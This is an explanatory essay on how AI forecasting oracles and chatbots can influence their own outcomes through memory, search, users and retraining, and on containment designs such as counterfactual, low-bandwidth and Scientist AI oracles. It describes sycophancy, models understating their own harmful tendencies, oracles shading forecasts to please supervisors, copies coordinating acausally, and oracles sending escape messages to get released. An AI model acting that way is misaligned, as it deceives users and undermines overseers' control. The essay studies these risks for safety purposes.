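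Hudson and Treutlein's distinction between causal and acausal oracles matters more when many copies of a frozen oracle are in use. The copies have the same weights, so one copy's answer is good evidence of how the others will answer similar questions. An oracle that uses causal decision theory considers only the effects of its own answer, while an acausal oracle also considers what its answer implies about the other copies. An acausal oracle might give a slightly less accurate answer that makes other copies' questions easier, because doing so is evidence that they are doing the same for it. This could happen even if each copy cares only about its own episode. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training produces causal oracles, but a clever acausal oracle would behave just like a causal one on historical data.

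### Habits from training on approval

Chat models' answers also had effects during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ratings that guide training depend on the model's answers, so these models do not meet the condition under which Finnveden expected a frozen predictor to be safe.

Suppose raters approve of 70% of the answers that agree with their mistaken opinions and 60% of the answers that correct them. Training will then make the model more likely to agree, although nobody intended this. The model can have this habit without predicting anyone's reaction or representing itself, so the habit bypasses steps 1 to 3. Freezing preserves the habit. New users' approval can't strengthen it in the weights, and their complaints can remove it only within one conversation.

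Giving in to users in this way is called sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured it by asking models questions with known answers and recording how often they abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The rate varied by subject, and different models shared part of this pattern. The experiment did not separate the effects of approval training from those of other training, so it does not show where the models got the habit.

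The models mostly predicted that they would not be sycophantic. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, so a developer who asked it whether it was sycophantic would have got false reassurance.

### What models know about their own behaviour

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises several results from 2025 that suggest models have considerable self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of insecure code, and the models could then report that they write insecure code, although no example had taught them to say so. If models can describe habits they picked up in training, a frozen oracle might also be able to describe how it tends to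 affect people.

In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested this with stricter comparisons. They measured the behaviour of 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, in nine evaluations of behaviours including sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They then asked each model how often it would show a given behaviour under different conditions. The table shows how well various predictions matched the measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the orderings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

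| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself, given its record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
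| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. With the exact questions, a model's answers matched its own behaviour hardly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The largest models were no better than the small ones at identifying their own tendencies. Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, reporting a rate of harmful behaviour that was on average 15 percentage points lower than when asked the same question about AI agents in general.

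These findings may be consistent with the 2025 results. Binder and colleagues asked models about properties of single responses, which a model might infer from the computation that produces the response, but no single forward pass contains the rate of sycophancy across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar also argue that the average behaviour of other models is a harder standard to beat than a single model trained to imitate the one being tested.

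Researchers tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the fine-tuning also changed that behaviour, so they were partly describing their earlier selves. Freezing avoids this problem, since a developer can measure a frozen model and put the results in its context. But that would give the model no special insight. When the researchers showed a model's record to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, it predicted the first model's behaviour better than the first model did, with a correlation of 0.28 instead of 0.19.

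Poor self-knowledge does little to stop a model from taking the four-step route, because the route requires only a general theory of AI systems. To predict a bank run, the oracle needs information about how depositors react when an AI announces a 40% risk, and it can learn that from text about other systems. This is the outside view that Maxwell worried about. But Blandfort and Pawar asked models how they would behave, not how readers would react to the models' answers, so their results provide little evidence about how well a model can carry out step 3.

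An oracle could therefore correctly predict that a high forecast will cause a panic among the depositors, but sincerely and wrongly deny that it lowers its forecasts to please the supervisor. The developer would have to measure its forecasts to find this out. If that isn't possible, Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest asking the oracle what a capable AI system would do in its place, which gives an answer that is about as accurate as the oracle's answer about itself and less flattering.

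## Memory, web search and retraining between sessions

An oracle that answers each question as a fresh copy can learn from its previous answer only if something outside the copy that gave it keeps a trace of it. Four things can keep such a trace. Three leave the weights unchanged, and the fourth changes them only when the developer releases a new model.

| Carrier | What a session leaves behind | How a later session receives it | What would cut the link |
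|---|---|---|---|
| Notes kept by the scaffold | Facts about the user, or lessons from a task | The scaffold adds some of the notes to the context | Deleting the notes, or starting every session from the same fixed set |
| Web pages and documents | The model's published answers, and reports about them | A search tool returns them | No search, or a search limited to pages older than the model's first answer |
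| The user | Memories of earlier answers, and habits of asking | The next question | Questions in a fixed form, which is only a partial cut |
| Logs | Transcripts, ratings and outcomes | The weights of the next model | Training and choosing successors on data that no version's answers influenced |

### Notes that a frozen model writes for itself

A chatbot product can keep a list of facts about each user, such as a job or a preferred tone, and paste it into every new conversation. Agents, which are models that a scaffold runs through many steps with software tools, can also keep notes on how to do their work. *Memento-Skills* (2026) divides the process into reading, acting and writing. If t now counts sessions instead of turns, we can write it as

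aₜ = f(θ, (s, R(Mₜ, uₜ), uₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = W(Mₜ, uₜ, aₜ, eₜ)

M is the store of notes, R retrieves the notes relevant to the question u, e is any feedback that arrived, and W adds new notes. M can change between sessions while the weights θ stay fixed, so the same question can get a different answer in a later session. Wiping the context after each session does not change M.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a store of this kind. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. Before a task, the scaffold finds notes from similar tasks and adds them to the model's instructions. Afterwards, a language model judges, without seeing the right answer, whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent writes new notes about both successes and failures. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the notes raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for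 Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Storing full records of earlier attempts helped less, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate only to 42.1%.

The agents did the tasks one after another, so these gains came from lessons about earlier tasks, and nobody told the agents which attempts had worked. However, a wrong judgment about whether an attempt worked also becomes a lesson, and the system only adds notes, with no step for removing them.

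In the experiments of *Learning on the Job*, the feedback was always correct. An agent handled 97 customer-service tasks for a bank, four times each, while another model played the customer. The agent could always search about 700 policy documents, and in some runs it could also search its own notes, which started empty. After each conversation, it received feedback on whether it had succeeded. In one condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. It then wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". The table gives the average success rate over the four attempts.

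| Model | No notes | Own notes, verdict only | Own notes, with corrections | The other model's finished notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own, partly because Claude had solved many more of the tasks and partly because the finished notes were available from the first attempt. Claude also benefited from the notes of a much weaker model. So if a developer replaces an oracle but keeps its notes, the new model can still use lessons from the old one.

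The improvement was narrow, though, because a rule mainly helped when the same situation came back. On the first attempt at each task, agents with notes did about as well as agents without them, even late in the run, when the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks. The corrections had also contained the answer, and the company that makes the memory system ran the study, with one run per condition. Still, an oracle does meet recurring situations when the same supervisor asks it the same sort of question every morning.

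### Notes compared with fine-tuning

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compared storing notes with changing a model's weights on a robotics task, in which the model looks at images and moves a single arm to a target. A teacher model retrieved lessons and pictures from a store of its own past attempts. Tu then fine-tuned student models on the teacher's behaviour and tested them with and without access to that store. Students trained on the behaviour of the teacher with its memory scored one percentage point higher than students trained on actions alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving students access to the store while their weights stayed fixed added 34 points and brought them to about the teacher's level of 49.3%.

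Tu withdraws the claim that fine-tuning stores the experience but does not call it refuted, because the test was too small to detect such an effect. The result agrees with Saka's finding that models used facts in the prompt better than facts that simple training had stored in the weights.

Developers can also train a model to keep better notes before they freeze it. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) describes training small Qwen models to manage their memory in ordinary files, using 6,400 practice episodes per run. To isolate what the memory contributes, the experiments also remove the content of a saved note and trace a single note from when the model writes it to when the model reads it back. An oracle's developer could run the same check by blanking a note about a supervisor and asking the question again.

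Critics reply that such an agent has not really learned. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls it a "frozen novice", because it is no more competent than before whenever the scaffold doesn't supply the note. That is correct, but it is mostly an advantage for an oracle, because a developer can read the notes and delete one to restore the earlier behaviour, which is much harder after a change to the weights.

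### What a store would do to the bank oracle

A memory store shared between users would remove one of the limits that frozen weights seemed to guarantee. In the earlier example of the thousand regulators, the probability that high forecasts cause runs never rose above 17% in any conversation. If the scaffold saves the regulators' reports in a shared store, the third regulator's conversation starts at 80% and the fourth's at nearly 99%. The memory system in *Learning on the Job* also works across users. The model is instructed to save general patterns and leave out names and account numbers, so keeping customers' details from one another depends largely on the model following that instruction.

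In the same system, agents also report whether a retrieved note proved useful, and those reports help determine which notes come up in later searches. Suppose the oracle has a note that a certain supervisor dislikes forecasts above 10%, and answers that follow it get good marks. The note would then come up more often and shape more answers. This is selection for the effects of past answers, as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, except that the scaffold promotes notes instead of copying networks. Frozen weights don't prevent this, because the equivalent of step 4 in the bank's loop happens in the store.

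Memory stores can also lose information. *Learning on the Job* cites an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's memory destroyed 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on the agent's behaviour. An oracle that had noted "do not adjust forecasts to complaints" might lose that note while the complaints remain in its memory.

Developers can control what enters the store, which is less drastic than deleting it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes this for credit-scoring agents. The weights stay fixed, and a change to the scaffold takes effect only after a gate has checked it and recorded the decision in a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The paper tested this in a simulation without a language model, which shows that the gate and the log work, but not how well a gate would recognise a manipulative note. Developers can also make the store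 read-only, so that the oracle keeps whatever the notes already contain but adds nothing to them.

### When a chatbot finds its own record

The web can serve as a memory that the developer never set up. Over the July 4 weekend of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

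Grok's earlier posts reached it again through web search. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, published in the middle of that month. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". According to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, Grok gave that as its name. The conversation need not have contained any trace of the earlier posts, because other people had kept a record of them online, and they could then post Grok's new answer too.

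xAI described a second fault in the same statement. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, and it searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. This search depended on the model identifying itself with a product that it could read about.

The surname case resembles Bunthut's paperclip story about a self-confirming false belief. Grok could come to call itself MechaHitler just by looking itself up and trusting the result, without any wish for the name.

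xAI's remedy was another change to the instructions. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, the new text told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The pages stayed online and Grok could still search, so the remedy works only as long as the model recognises such pages and follows the instruction.

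Search could restart the climb in the bank oracle's forecasts, because newspaper reports of last year's runs would put the outcomes back into its context. The developer could restrict the search to pages older than the first forecast, but then the oracle would miss current news about the banks, which is presumably what the search tool is for. Filtering out pages that mention the oracle would lose less news, but it would still let through reports that cover the runs without saying what caused them.

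### The user remembers

Users can remember earlier sessions whatever the model's memory settings. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that even a model that developers train once and never update can be part of a feedback loop, because its outputs change the world that its inputs come from.

Depositors, for example, may come to take the oracle less seriously. Its forecast of 40% was a false alarm for 574 of the thousand banks. Suppose depositors become used to this and react half as strongly the next year. On the sloping part of the curve, the probability of a run is now

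r(0.40) = 0.05 + 0.94 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.238.

The oracle still announces 40%, but only 238 banks suffer runs, and its error has grown from under 3 percentage points to more than 16. The developer's pre-release tests were correct at the time, but they no longer describe the current depositors.

The person asking the questions also adapts. A supervisor may find that "Is this bank sound?" gets a calmer answer than "Could this bank fail?", and settle on the first wording without noticing. That habit then gives the oracle the same information as a stored note that calm answers are welcome. A developer can remove this signal by having a program ask every question in the same words, but people would still decide which banks to ask about, and when, based on the oracle's earlier answers.

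### Successors as a slow loop

A developer who freezes each model but trains the next one on the results still runs the retraining loop, one step per release. If a new bank oracle is released every year and fits the previous year's outcomes, the forecast goes from 40% to 99% in five releases, even though each version's weights stay frozen while it is in service.

Developers also use people's reactions to choose which version to release. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), they collect these reactions before a commercial release by putting new models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, giving selected business customers private previews, and sending randomly chosen users of an existing product to the new version. These tests can reveal faults that fixed benchmarks miss, but they favour the more agreeable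 version.

Notes can also end up in the weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) presents a method for deciding when an agent's stored experience should enter training and when the developer can remove the external records. After both steps, the lesson remains in the weights, but the developer no longer has a readable copy of it. Public web pages can also enter the weights through training. For example, reports about Grok's posts are now available to anyone who gathers web text for a new model.

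A frozen system's behavior can also change when someone else updates a system it relies on. CERRE gives the example of a hospital alarm that sets its thresholds using a risk score from another company's system. If that company retrains its system on more patients, the scores shift and the alarm may perform worse, although nobody has changed the alarm itself. An oracle that reads other companies' forecasts is likewise affected by when those companies retrain their models.

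### How the law draws the line

Whether any of this counts as learning matters to lawyers. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises government guidance from New South Wales for describing agents that "adapt continuously through learning". Standard agents run on a frozen model, and in the paper's view neither pasting old logs into the context nor retrieving documents is learning in the machine-learning sense. That is a fair description of the weights, but it misses changes in behaviour. An agent that solves 17% of its tasks instead of 6.4% has changed in the way that matters to a customer or a regulator.

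Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It is unsettled whether this rule covers a fixed model with a memory store. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as covering systems that keep updating their parameters, but add that a fixed model's feedback loops may still come under the general duty of accuracy in Article 15(1). Other Commission texts use broader wording. *Recital 128* explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as self-learning that may produce different results for the same inputs. A model with a memory store fits that description if "input" means the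 user's question, but not if it means the whole context. The first reading seems better, because the Act regulates whole systems, including their databases, and not only models. However, the guidelines are not binding, and their passage on adaptiveness doesn't mention memory stores. On when a changed system needs a new assessment, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats retrieval and learning within a session as acceptable if the provider anticipated them, and weight updates as changes that may need reassessment. A blog post of the same name by adamleonsmith places lasting shifts in memory across sessions in the hardest category, which it calls emergent drift. In June 2026, according to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on such modifications. The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027.

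## Oracle designs that restrict more than the weights

Deleting notes or restricting a search tool limits an oracle's information about its influence. Some researchers have instead tried to design oracles that gain nothing by using their influence, however much information they have about it. One of these designs lets the weights keep changing after release.

### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

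Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The oracle gives an answer, o, to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is called an erasure, E, and has a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
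4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its honest expectation. One example is −(F − o)². The best answer is then E(F | E), the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads o. A manipulative answer earns nothing when people read it, and it has nobody to manipulate when they don't.

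Unlike a frozen model, the counterfactual oracle can keep training, but only on outcomes its forecasts could not have influenced. This retraining would not drive the bank oracle towards 99%, because bank runs in the rounds where its forecast is hidden would still occur at the rate they do without a forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies with profits from 0 to 25. When the oracle's forecast is public, a company makes 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A small neural network trained only on the hidden forecasts reached zero error on those but not on the published ones, because a counterfactual oracle predicts what a company would make if nobody saw the forecast. In the example, the correct public forecast would have been 10.5, since 4.2 +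 6.3 = 10.5.

The design has other drawbacks. If the erasure probability is 1%, the oracle gets about one training example from every hundred questions. The automatic system must be able to check the answer without human judgement, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate that system. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure.

Users also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because if the first oracle predicts that they will, its forecast will describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's online announcement of the work, suggested designing the oracle to forecast as if all its later answers will be hidden too. Armstrong replied that such a world is extremely improbable and would contain a very frustrated user, whose behaviour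 would affect all the forecasts. If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million.

### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a list, L, that its keepers consider safe. In the extreme case the list is "yes" and "no", and neither word is likely to talk anyone into releasing the oracle. A longer list could contain every message below the estimated length of the shortest dangerous one. People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. To find out which company's shares will do best next week, the users could make L a list of companies and set the reward to

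R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one. The best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

A short list of allowed answers has no room for blackmail or a long persuasive argument, but it can still include a self-fulfilling forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions, such as the bank question, are those where giving an answer turns an unlikely outcome into a likely one. If the list for that question contained only 5%, 40% and 99%, an oracle rewarded for a small squared error would choose 99%.

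The low-bandwidth oracle may also need to know its users well. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that users could leave their criteria unstated and let a sufficiently intelligent oracle work out what they want. This could make the oracle more useful, but it conflicts with the aim of keeping the oracle from building up knowledge of its users.

Using several oracles can defeat the purpose of the list. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits, but the keepers trust only messages of up to 5 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half might be harmless on its own, but the two together might form a message that gets both oracles released. The keepers can avoid this only if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

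### Why the oracle must care about only one question

Both designs assume that the oracle maximizes only the reward in its current episode. A reader of *Oracle paper* described a counterfactual oracle without this limit. It answers every question with the same escape message, and eventually someone reads the message and releases the oracle. Armstrong replied that an oracle with episodic rewards gains no reward from this, because its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. The reader objected that this just assumes the AI will behave well. Armstrong answered that designers choose the reward, so they can define it and train the oracle one episode at a time.

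That determines what earns a reward, but not what goal the trained network will have. Hudson and Treutlein pointed out that an oracle whose goal spans many episodes can do just as well in training as one whose goal covers a single episode.

Another reader raised a problem that remains even if the oracle cares about only one episode. Suppose there are other oracles, and any that escaped would free the rest. An oracle might reason that the others think as it does, so if it gives an escape message, they probably gave one earlier. Its own message would then be evidence that one of them is already free and will release it before it shuts down. The message doesn't cause the release, so an oracle that considers only the effects of its answer would ignore this argument.

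An honest oracle can also pass on somebody else's manipulation. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask these oracles. One entrant proposed that, after an erasure, the user should wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle's task is to predict that message, so when there is no erasure, the user reads the predicted message a week early. The entrant also saw a danger in linking many such messages to look further ahead. If a hostile AI eventually took over in the world where the erasure happened, it could write the messages, and the oracle would accurately predict them and show them to the user in the present.

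Users could break these chains by waiting N days after an erasure before using any oracle that looks N days ahead. This wouldn't stop a hostile AI that arose within those N days. But as one commenter pointed out, such an AI would also have to be willing to sacrifice something in its own world to gain power in a different one.

Armstrong acknowledges that safety makes both oracles less useful. Users can't ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify terms, and a counterfactual answer may not mean much in the real world. Users can still ask some questions indirectly. For example, to choose a research team to fund, they can promise that, after an erasure, they will fund two random teams for a year and compare them. They then ask the counterfactual oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others.

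### The Scientist AI Predictor

With the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues aim to train a predictor that has no preferences about the world, so that people can read every answer that passes a safety check. Their paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not present a working one. LawZero, the organisation behind the design, is developing it in stages, according to *The Scientist AI* by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues.

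The Predictor, Q, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, which results from updating a broad prior over possible causal explanations of the world on a dataset Dₙ of n records. Each record is marked either as a fact, such as a measurement, or as a claim that someone made. For example, "The Earth is flat" is recorded as "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat". However often people repeat the claim, it is mainly evidence about the people who make it.

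The design restricts the Predictor in four ways that matter for the interaction loop:

- The dataset is fixed during a training run. The results of the Predictor's answers can enter only a later, larger dataset, which developers use for a new run.
- Training is consequence-invariant. Nothing in the training objective, the weight updates or the choice of checkpoint may favour a Predictor because of what its answers bring about, or because of what anyone expects or wants them to bring about. This also rules out choosing checkpoints by their results in deployment.
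- The Predictor is stateless, with no memory that it can write to between queries.
- The Predictor treats its own published answers as interventions, which the do-operator marks. Publishing a 40% forecast can change its beliefs about what depositors will do next, but not about what is already in the bank's accounts.

Despite the ban on rewarding consequences, developers can still train the Predictor to say what would follow from publishing a forecast, as long as they score its answers on how closely they match Pₙ and not on whether they like the result. One way is to train its beliefs about the past on the dataset, then use those beliefs to train its predictions about the future. A stop-gradient between the two prevents errors about the future from changing beliefs about the past.

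Retraining on a larger dataset resembles the slow loop between releases, but drift is less likely if the records include the forecast that preceded each outcome. A good Predictor could then learn how often banks fail after a 5% forecast and after a 40% forecast, rather than learning a single average that rises each year.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally, using relabellings of the future that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. An invariant Predictor gives a question and its relabelled version the same probability. For example, suppose a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever probability the system announces between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in this range comes true.

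A system could try to move the marker to 5 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. But left and right are interchangeable here, so an invariant Predictor that announces 75% at −3 must announce 25% at 3, and it must announce 50% at 0. It therefore can't steer towards 5 from every position. It can still steer towards 0, because steering towards the middle is symmetric between left and right.

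Bengio and colleagues note that this protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. A bank run and a quiet year aren't symmetric, so the formal property probably gives the bank less protection than the marker. The requirement applies only to the training process, so the finished Predictor's errors could still be lopsided by accident. They concede that the requirement is difficult to test by observing behaviour.

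### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. The designers define "dangerous" in terms of a chosen harm H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They also add a guardrail to the scaffold. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability p of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more. Log-odds rise by about 0.7 when a probability goes from 1% to 2%.

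A Predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its whole deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a second limit, A_safe. Since the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, this generally requires the Predictor to underestimate the harm again and again. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every stage of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups with nearly the same training loss, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

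The proof is short, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

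Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that generally underestimates gradual psychological harm could make most of the 10,000 errors without any plan to hurt anyone. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the training loss.

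The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident if a feature it rewards is common among them. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The safety case also assumes that an exact Bayesian posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, and that the prior and the data are neutral. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, or several Predictors that influence one another.

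### Putting the history back

A stateless Predictor can still receive past exchanges, because a scaffold can put them into x, just as it puts a conversation into a chatbot's context. Bengio and colleagues allow the context for the guardrail's harm estimates to include a history of past queries. If the scaffold adds last month's forecasts, their outcomes and the supervisor's complaints, the Predictor can learn from all of them.

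The guarantee about training still holds, because the history doesn't change Q and played no part in selecting it. The aim of honesty is also unchanged, because Pₙ(y | x) means the same thing whether x is long or short. A complaint about false alarms enters x as a record that the supervisor complained, so it should lower the forecast only as far as it is evidence about the banks. The Predictor's training doesn't reward it for pleasing the supervisor. However, the scaffold must mark the system's own earlier forecasts as interventions, or the Predictor might treat them as evidence about the banks.

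However, a scaffold that supplies the interaction history gives the Predictor knowledge of its users. It also makes tests with short queries weaker evidence about the Predictor's behaviour, as they are for a chatbot. The bound still has the same form, but a Predictor that can see its earlier answers may be able to coordinate its errors more easily. Bengio and colleagues count statelessness as an extra protection against strategies that need memory, and the scaffold removes it.

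The guardrail has a related weakness, because it checks one answer at a time. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, the probability of harm goes from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues say developers have to check the total separately, and they suggest a running risk budget. This requires the scaffold to record what it has already released, so some memory outside the Predictor can make the system safer.

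### Does ignoring influence cost accuracy?

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a dilemma. A predictor that ignores its own influence risks systematic errors, like the forecast of 6 for a company that went on to make 7.8, but one that accounts for its influence may have an incentive to use it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, raises the first problem as an objection to counterfactual questions. The forecast describes a world where nobody reads it, and someone who has just read it is no longer in that world.

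In reply, the Scientist AI's designers separate predicting an influence from choosing it. During training, the Predictor answers questions of the form "if the system were to announce q, how probable would y be?", for many values of q. It never chooses q. In deployment, the scaffold looks for a forecast that meets the consistency condition

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

Such a forecast is a fixed point by the Predictor's own estimate. In the company experiment, the same condition would give 10.5.

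The reply works only if the Predictor can accurately judge announcements that nobody has made. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem, and Heitzig points out that only the announced forecast can be checked against an outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding training data from small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes. It is unclear how much these would teach a Predictor about how real depositors would react.

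Some questions have no fixed point. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), people take precautions against Covid-19 only if the forecast probability of a surge is above 50%. The precautions always prevent the surge, and without them it always comes, so no forecast can match the probability that results from it.

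When no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose the one with the smallest mismatch. In this example, that forecast is 50%, which is off by 50 percentage points and lets the surge happen. A forecast of 51% would be off by 51 points but would prevent the surge. Most people would accept one more point of error to avoid it, so a scaffold should not choose forecasts by mismatch alone.

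Forecasting the outcome of each response separately avoids the contradiction. The oracle can correctly forecast that a surge is certain without precautions and impossible with them. This works as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the precautions.

### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

Other questions have several fixed points. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once announced, although the 80% forecast is unstable. If the oracle gave no answer, the chance of success would be 40%.

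Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which has to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the prediction that commits least about the future. These two criteria can conflict. If committing least means staying closest to even odds, it selects the 37% forecast in the bank example, at which about 370 of the thousand banks fail, while the harm criterion selects the 5% forecast.

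Heitzig worries that a system could learn to exploit any discretion over which fixed point it announces. Heitzig's oracle therefore announces a set of probabilities, C, selected by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the oracle announces C. Readers may narrow C down to any smaller set C′ and act on that, so the announcement should contain exactly the probabilities that could result:

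C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Several sets can meet this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest one, called the least fixed point. The oracle always announces that set, so it has no choice to make. A program finds the set by starting with the result of saying nothing, adding the result of announcing that result, and then repeatedly adding the results of announcing any part of the set so far. Sometimes it must also add the value that these results approach.

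If the oracle may announce only intervals, then under mild conditions its answer runs from the outcome without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the startup, the outcome without a forecast is 40%. Repeated forecasting moves it to 31%, then 23%, and eventually approaches 10%, so the oracle announces "10% to 40%".

The result leaves out the two optimistic fixed points, because repeated forecasting from 40% never reaches them. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed version that includes every fixed point, in which the oracle announces "10% to 90%". If the oracle isn't limited to intervals and vague answers unsettle the founder, the smallest set splits into a block from 10% to about 26% and scattered points above it.

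In Hudson's design, the oracle forecasts the outcome of each action, and the person asking picks the action they like best. With a single predictor, this creates a new incentive to lie. In an example by Othman and Sandholm that Hudson repeats, action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25% of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, the person picks A and the expected score is −0.69. If it says that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the person picks B, which is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

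Hudson's solution is a joint scoring rule for two or more predictors. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's:

S₁ = s(p₁) − s(p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the chosen action, and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. For each action, the person believes the more favourable forecast. If one predictor lies about A and the other is honest, the person still picks A and the liar loses 0.22 on average. If both tell the same lie, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Steering the person towards a predictable action no longer helps a predictor, because it makes the task equally easy for both.

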